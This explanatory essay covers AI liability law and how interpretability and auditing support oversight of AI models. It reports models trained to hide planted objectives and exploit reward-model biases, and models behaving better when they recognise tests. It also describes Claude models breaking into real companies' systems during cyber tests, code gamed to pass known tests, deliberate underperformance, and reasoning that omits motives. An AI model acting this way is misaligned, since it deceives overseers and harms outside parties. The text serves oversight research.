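In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person has to prove what went wrong, which is very hard if even the manufacturer can't explain its product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly removes this difficulty. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

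Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a child because its vision model failed to recognise the child. The parents don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable way. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the mower was defective.

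Even if the manufacturer disclosed every parameter, the parents' experts might still be unable to say why the model missed the child. The directive therefore includes another presumption for cases where technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The parents then need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, was likely, and the court presumes the defect or link unless the manufacturer disproves it. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Its example of a causal link that is hard to prove is one that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

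The model is as opaque as before, but its opacity is now a risk for the manufacturer as well as for the injured person. The manufacturer has a defence if it can replay the accident and show that the mower would have stopped for any visible person, but it may have none if it kept no logs. Courts can hold several companies jointly liable for the same damage, so the parents could recover the full amount from any one of them. The companies would then have to settle among themselves how much the camera and the vision model each contributed.

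These rules wouldn't help the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Commission had proposed a separate law that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove in similar ways, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant could still seek compensation under the GDPR if the bank had violated it, but would have to show that the violation caused the loss.

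### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Three American states regulate the largest developers of advanced AI without requiring them to explain individual outputs. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws require developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois will also require an independent audit every year from 2028.

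A developer can publish a framework without knowing how its model works, and an auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. Incident reports depend even less on an explanation because they are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to untangle the three faults of August 2025. These laws are about other kinds of incident, but that delay suggests that a report will often have to describe an incident before anyone knows its cause.

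Early reports could still be useful, because if several developers reported similar failures, an authority could warn others before anyone had found the cause. But frameworks and reports don't help the loan applicant, who wants an explanation of one decision that is unlikely to have caused a catastrophe.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that lawmakers should not accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for the reasons behind that decision and test them. If there were no reasons, Kroll calls the result malpractice by the people in charge, not a property of the technology.

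Kroll thinks people can understand a system through its goals and design, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, even if they can't follow its mechanism. Aviation depends on complex systems that still come with strong safety guarantees. In lending, a model might learn that well-dressed people are more likely to repay. Since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and people could easily dress up to deceive the model, a competent review should reject the model. The reviewers need to know that the model uses clothing, but they don't need to identify the weights involved.

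Kroll also doubts that explanations for individuals are a good remedy, partly because they can miss unfairness between groups. Suppose a bank's model requires a monthly income of €2,400 from one group and €2,600 from another with the same finances. If an applicant from each group earns €2,300, the bank tells the first that they needed €100 more and the second that they needed €300 more. Both explanations are true, but neither applicant can see the discrimination from their own explanation. An authority could find it by comparing many decisions, without examining the model's internal workings.

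Knowing how a system works also doesn't show how changing it will affect people. In another of Kroll's examples, a credit system underrates a minority. Raising everyone's score in that group might lead to loans for people who can't repay them, and leave the community worse off. The lender has to study the results of its decisions as well as how the model makes them.

Kroll instead asks for a record of the "assumptions, choices, and adequacy determinations" behind a system. In later work, Kroll developed this into a demand for traceability, meaning records that connect a system's behaviour to how and why people built it. For the loan model, these records would show who chose the 5% limit, why the supplier included addresses, which tests it ran, and who approved the system despite any poor results. Much of Annex IV follows the same approach.

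Such records are necessary even for the explanations that Kroll considers less important. Mittelstadt uses "traceability" to mean the evidence needed to investigate a system's behaviour, and notes that nobody can explain that behaviour afterwards if the right data are missing. For example, a bank that has overwritten its old model can't tell a refused applicant what would have changed the result.

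But Mittelstadt separates questions about how people designed, tested and governed a system from questions about how the model works, and records mostly answer the first kind. For example, in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that it had no test for sycophancy before release and overruled testers who felt that something was off, but it doesn't show how the combined changes made the model flatter people. Kroll could fairly reply that the missing test was the failure that mattered, and that OpenAI didn't need to understand the parameters to withdraw the model.

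Kroll's argument is therefore strong as a case for holding companies responsible, but weaker as a claim about what people can know. Kroll writes that the mechanisms of a system "can always be examined and explained", but Anthropic's researchers, using circuit tracing, explained only a minority of the answers they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A bank could use a readable additive model instead of an opaque one, whereas the developer of a chat assistant can choose only whether to release an opaque model, and for what uses.

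Kroll's approach also relies heavily on testing, which assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure could remedy the opacity of a sentencing tool like COMPAS, whose methods are secret but fairly simple. Rost thinks disclosure works much less well for the most advanced models, which can recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on one person's ratings of six cases. But if a model does behave better during tests, its developer could record every result perfectly and still not know how it will behave in use.

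## What can interpretability contribute to oversight today?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its overseers have a reason to examine its internal workings as well as its answers. How much they can learn depends on their question. They might want to show that the model has some property, such as the ability to tell a test from real use, or that it lacks one, such as a hidden loyalty to a foreign government. After an incident, they might want to know why the model acted as it did.

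Showing that a property is present is easiest, because a single good experiment can be enough. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent "this is a test". If the model starts to misbehave when they weaken that direction, they have evidence that its good behavior depended on treating the situation as a test, even if they understand nothing else about the model.

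Showing that a property is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. Researchers may have looked in the wrong layer, and a behaviour that depends on an interaction may appear only when several conditions coincide. There are usually far too many combinations to test them all. An auditor who finds nothing also has to show that the search would have found the property if it were there.

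Explaining an action falls in between. Investigators know what happened and can rerun the model with changes. But several causes may each have been enough to produce the action, and analysts who use different methods may name different causes. People also tend to ask what the model believed or intended, which nobody can observe directly.

### A planted objective

Researchers can test whether auditors would notice a hidden property by planting one. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing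 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging, but Fraser-Taliente's group says that earlier successes with this model relied crucially on access to its training data, which outside auditors rarely have. When other researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (the tool that translates activations into features) trained on the model's own data, but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the fake documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the data for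 something incriminating.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a tool that doesn't need those data. One copy of the model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. Another copy, $R$, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

so the text has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, and it often isn't. The tool may claim that a passage names a particular Korean king when the passage only concerns Korean history. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several tokens.

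An AI auditor with this tool and an ordinary chat window could find the planted objective without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read texts that described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help.

The test was easier in one respect than an audit of an unfamiliar model, because earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias in the layer the tool read, just before the middle of the model. When a version of the tool read a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with only that version might have reported a few odd habits and missed the hidden objective.

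More access to the training data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the early data, which contained the fake study, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single planted objective is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, making four versions for each behaviour and 56 models in all. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained half the models on examples of the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

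An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best additional tools used a helper model to generate many varied prompts.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper that has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
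| Helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper that supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best of these prompting tools. On the models easiest to audit, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

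Which tools helped depended on the behaviour. One set of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the best prompting tools. For the models that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that used activations helped. Letting the models write the user's messages did help, because the users they invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

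The investigator also failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same evidence. Prompting isn't always the better method, either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

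The success rates show how much an overseer could conclude from a clean audit. Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that a model hides a certain behaviour, and $d$ the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the detection rate is 87%, which the best tool reached on the easiest group of models, a clean audit reduces the chance to about 1.4%. If the rate is 22%, the average over all tools on the hardest group, a clean audit reduces the chance only to 8%. Auditors of a real model don't know which rate applies.

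Even these figures may be too optimistic. Planting a behaviour by brief additional training tends to leave traces that are fairly easy to read, while a fault that developed gradually throughout training might not. *AuditBench* also includes only models with a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar tests to compare interpretability tools, it is unclear whether an advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

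### Internal evidence in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and risks. Some of the evidence in Anthropic's recent cards comes from examining the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers typically start with a worrying transcript, look for features that were active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build an attribution graph. They admit that this is unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or wording.

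In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations over a whole answer before looking for features. When asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, a small Qwen model had answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the features found after averaging directly picked out wrong answers to number puzzles.

Interpretability was more useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The language of the answer appeared in text descriptions of the model's activations long before the answer began, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, then searched for such examples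 and found them. The finding is convincing because it doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate, since the researchers used them only to decide what to look for.

Internal evidence has also shown a test result to be misleading. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The rate in ordinary use isn't necessarily 8%, because steering a model this way can itself introduce new behaviour, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show.

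Fraser-Taliente's group later looked for test awareness that Opus 4.6 did not write down. They used the tool to read 50 random tokens from each transcript and found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Nobody can check these readings against what the model actually believed, so the group checked whether they changed as expected. Detected awareness generally fell when the group made the prompts more realistic, and it was low in real conversations with users. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model didn't recognise a test.

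By November 2026 such measurements had become a regular part of the cards. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts are suspect still can't tell how far to discount the good results.

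Events outside the laboratory seem to have influenced Anthropic's overall judgement more than any of this did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

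The rating depends partly on the conclusion in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that unnoticed, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of them. Each argument alone is presented as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. Test awareness could weaken more than one of them, and the report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than Anthropic believes.

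### Why did the model break in?

In four of the incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how hard it was to establish that nothing similar had happened elsewhere. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. These searches could rely on written records of what models had already done, but there is no complete set of records to scan for what a model might do.

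The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people and organisations.

A model might attack a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise, or after correctly identifying it as a real outside target. These cases need different remedies but could produce exactly the same commands, so investigators want to know what was happening inside the model. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a similar investigation by Google DeepMind's safety team, in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself but the cause turned out to be ambiguous instructions (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

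A smaller case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how such an investigation works. Researchers asked the model to solve a sum with a calculator tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, even though its instructions told it to report results accurately. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that this outweighed the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Two methods support the finding about the calculation, but the conclusion about intent rests mostly on the timing of the references to deception, which is weaker evidence.

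### Written reasoning as an explanation

An investigator would usually start by reading what the model wrote before it acted. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can work out part of its answer in this text, but the text can also leave out factors that influenced the answer.

In 2025, researchers often tested faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that gave away the answer, and looking for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The models frequently used the hint without mentioning it. In a similar test in 2026, Fraser-Taliente's group asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed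 "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's activations, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the unmentioned reward had affected its choice.

Shah and Farquhar accept that written reasoning is often unfaithful, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, which the model could have done without writing anything. A model can do only so much calculation before it has to produce the next token. On a hard enough task, it must write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text has to contain information the model needed. Shah and Farquhar think the most worrying misbehaviour, such as planning a long sabotage and evading the monitors, would be hard enough to require this.

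The argument shows that the information is there, but not that a person could understand it. In practice, models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from text that people wrote. The argument also applies more to the steps of a plan than to the motive. For example, a model may need to write out how to break into a server, but not why.

The tasks that count as hard also change as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is still probably the easiest way to catch a model planning something harmful. But as an explanation of a particular decision, it needs to be checked against other evidence, because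 a motive missing from the text may still have influenced the decision.

### What should interpretability aim for?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that companies and governments should urgently invest in closing the gap. He compared the goal to a medical scan and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models. The *AuditBench* results are far from that standard. They count against relying on such a tool being ready in time, but they don't refute the case for investment, since slow progress on an urgent problem can be a reason to spend more.

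Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. Its work now includes probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Google uses them to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team leader Neel Nanda cited the Sonnet 4.5 case as one where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

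Nanda has also argued that interpretability won't reliably expose a deceptive model by itself, and should be one layer of protection among several. Layers help most when they fail in different cases. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, together they miss 4% when their failures are unrelated, but 20% when both miss the same ones. This is a good reason to keep a method that finds less than prompting overall. Tests and monitors that read only a model's text can all miss a model that behaves well when watched, while a probe might catch it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also treats the study of internal mechanisms as one method among many, and warns that partial understanding can create false confidence.

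Anthropic's team, once the best-known advocate of the more ambitious approach, has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Its priorities now include research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't write down and finding the causes of incidents. The team also continues some basic research into how models think and generalise.

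This is a sensible response to the evidence. Practical tools can find a property or help explain an incident without accounting for most of the model. However, a strong claim that a model has *no* dangerous property would probably require the more complete understanding that both teams have moved away from. Shah and Farquhar say that a test a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seems "very intractable".

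### Trust without an explanation

People often rely on things they can't explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argued that an AI system used in medicine can also deserve trust if it has been carefully tested, even when no one can explain it. An explanation may be worse evidence than a good trial, since medicine has a long history of treatments that had plausible theories behind them but didn't work.

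Testing can support precise claims. If a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent trials, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, however opaque the system is. But this estimate holds only for cases like those in the trials. Suppose a system that reads medical scans is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary scans and 20% of scans from an unusual machine. If one scan in 1,000 comes from that machine, the overall error rate is 0.12%, which looks excellent. If a hospital then buys more of the machines and they produce one scan in ten, the rate rises to about 2.1%, although the system hasn't changed.

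Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, place more trust in a system's users than in its test scores. They argue that people with good judgement and some basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. Their main examples are military. If software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, a trained operator can check the video and take no further action. If the same software controls a weapon that fires by itself, possibly out of radio range, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that the behaviour of opaque systems is harder to predict or rule out, and that a person formally in charge of a system may not be able to intervene in time.

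Judgement also depends on experience, and developers may replace a model within weeks, before its users have learned where it fails. Users can repeat their tests on each new version, but they can't test for a change in conditions that nobody has thought of. An explanation of how the model works can sometimes reveal such a change in advance. For example, OpenAI's researchers predicted from a small circuit in their model that very long lists would make it close too few brackets. Such predictions are still rare for the large models that companies now release.
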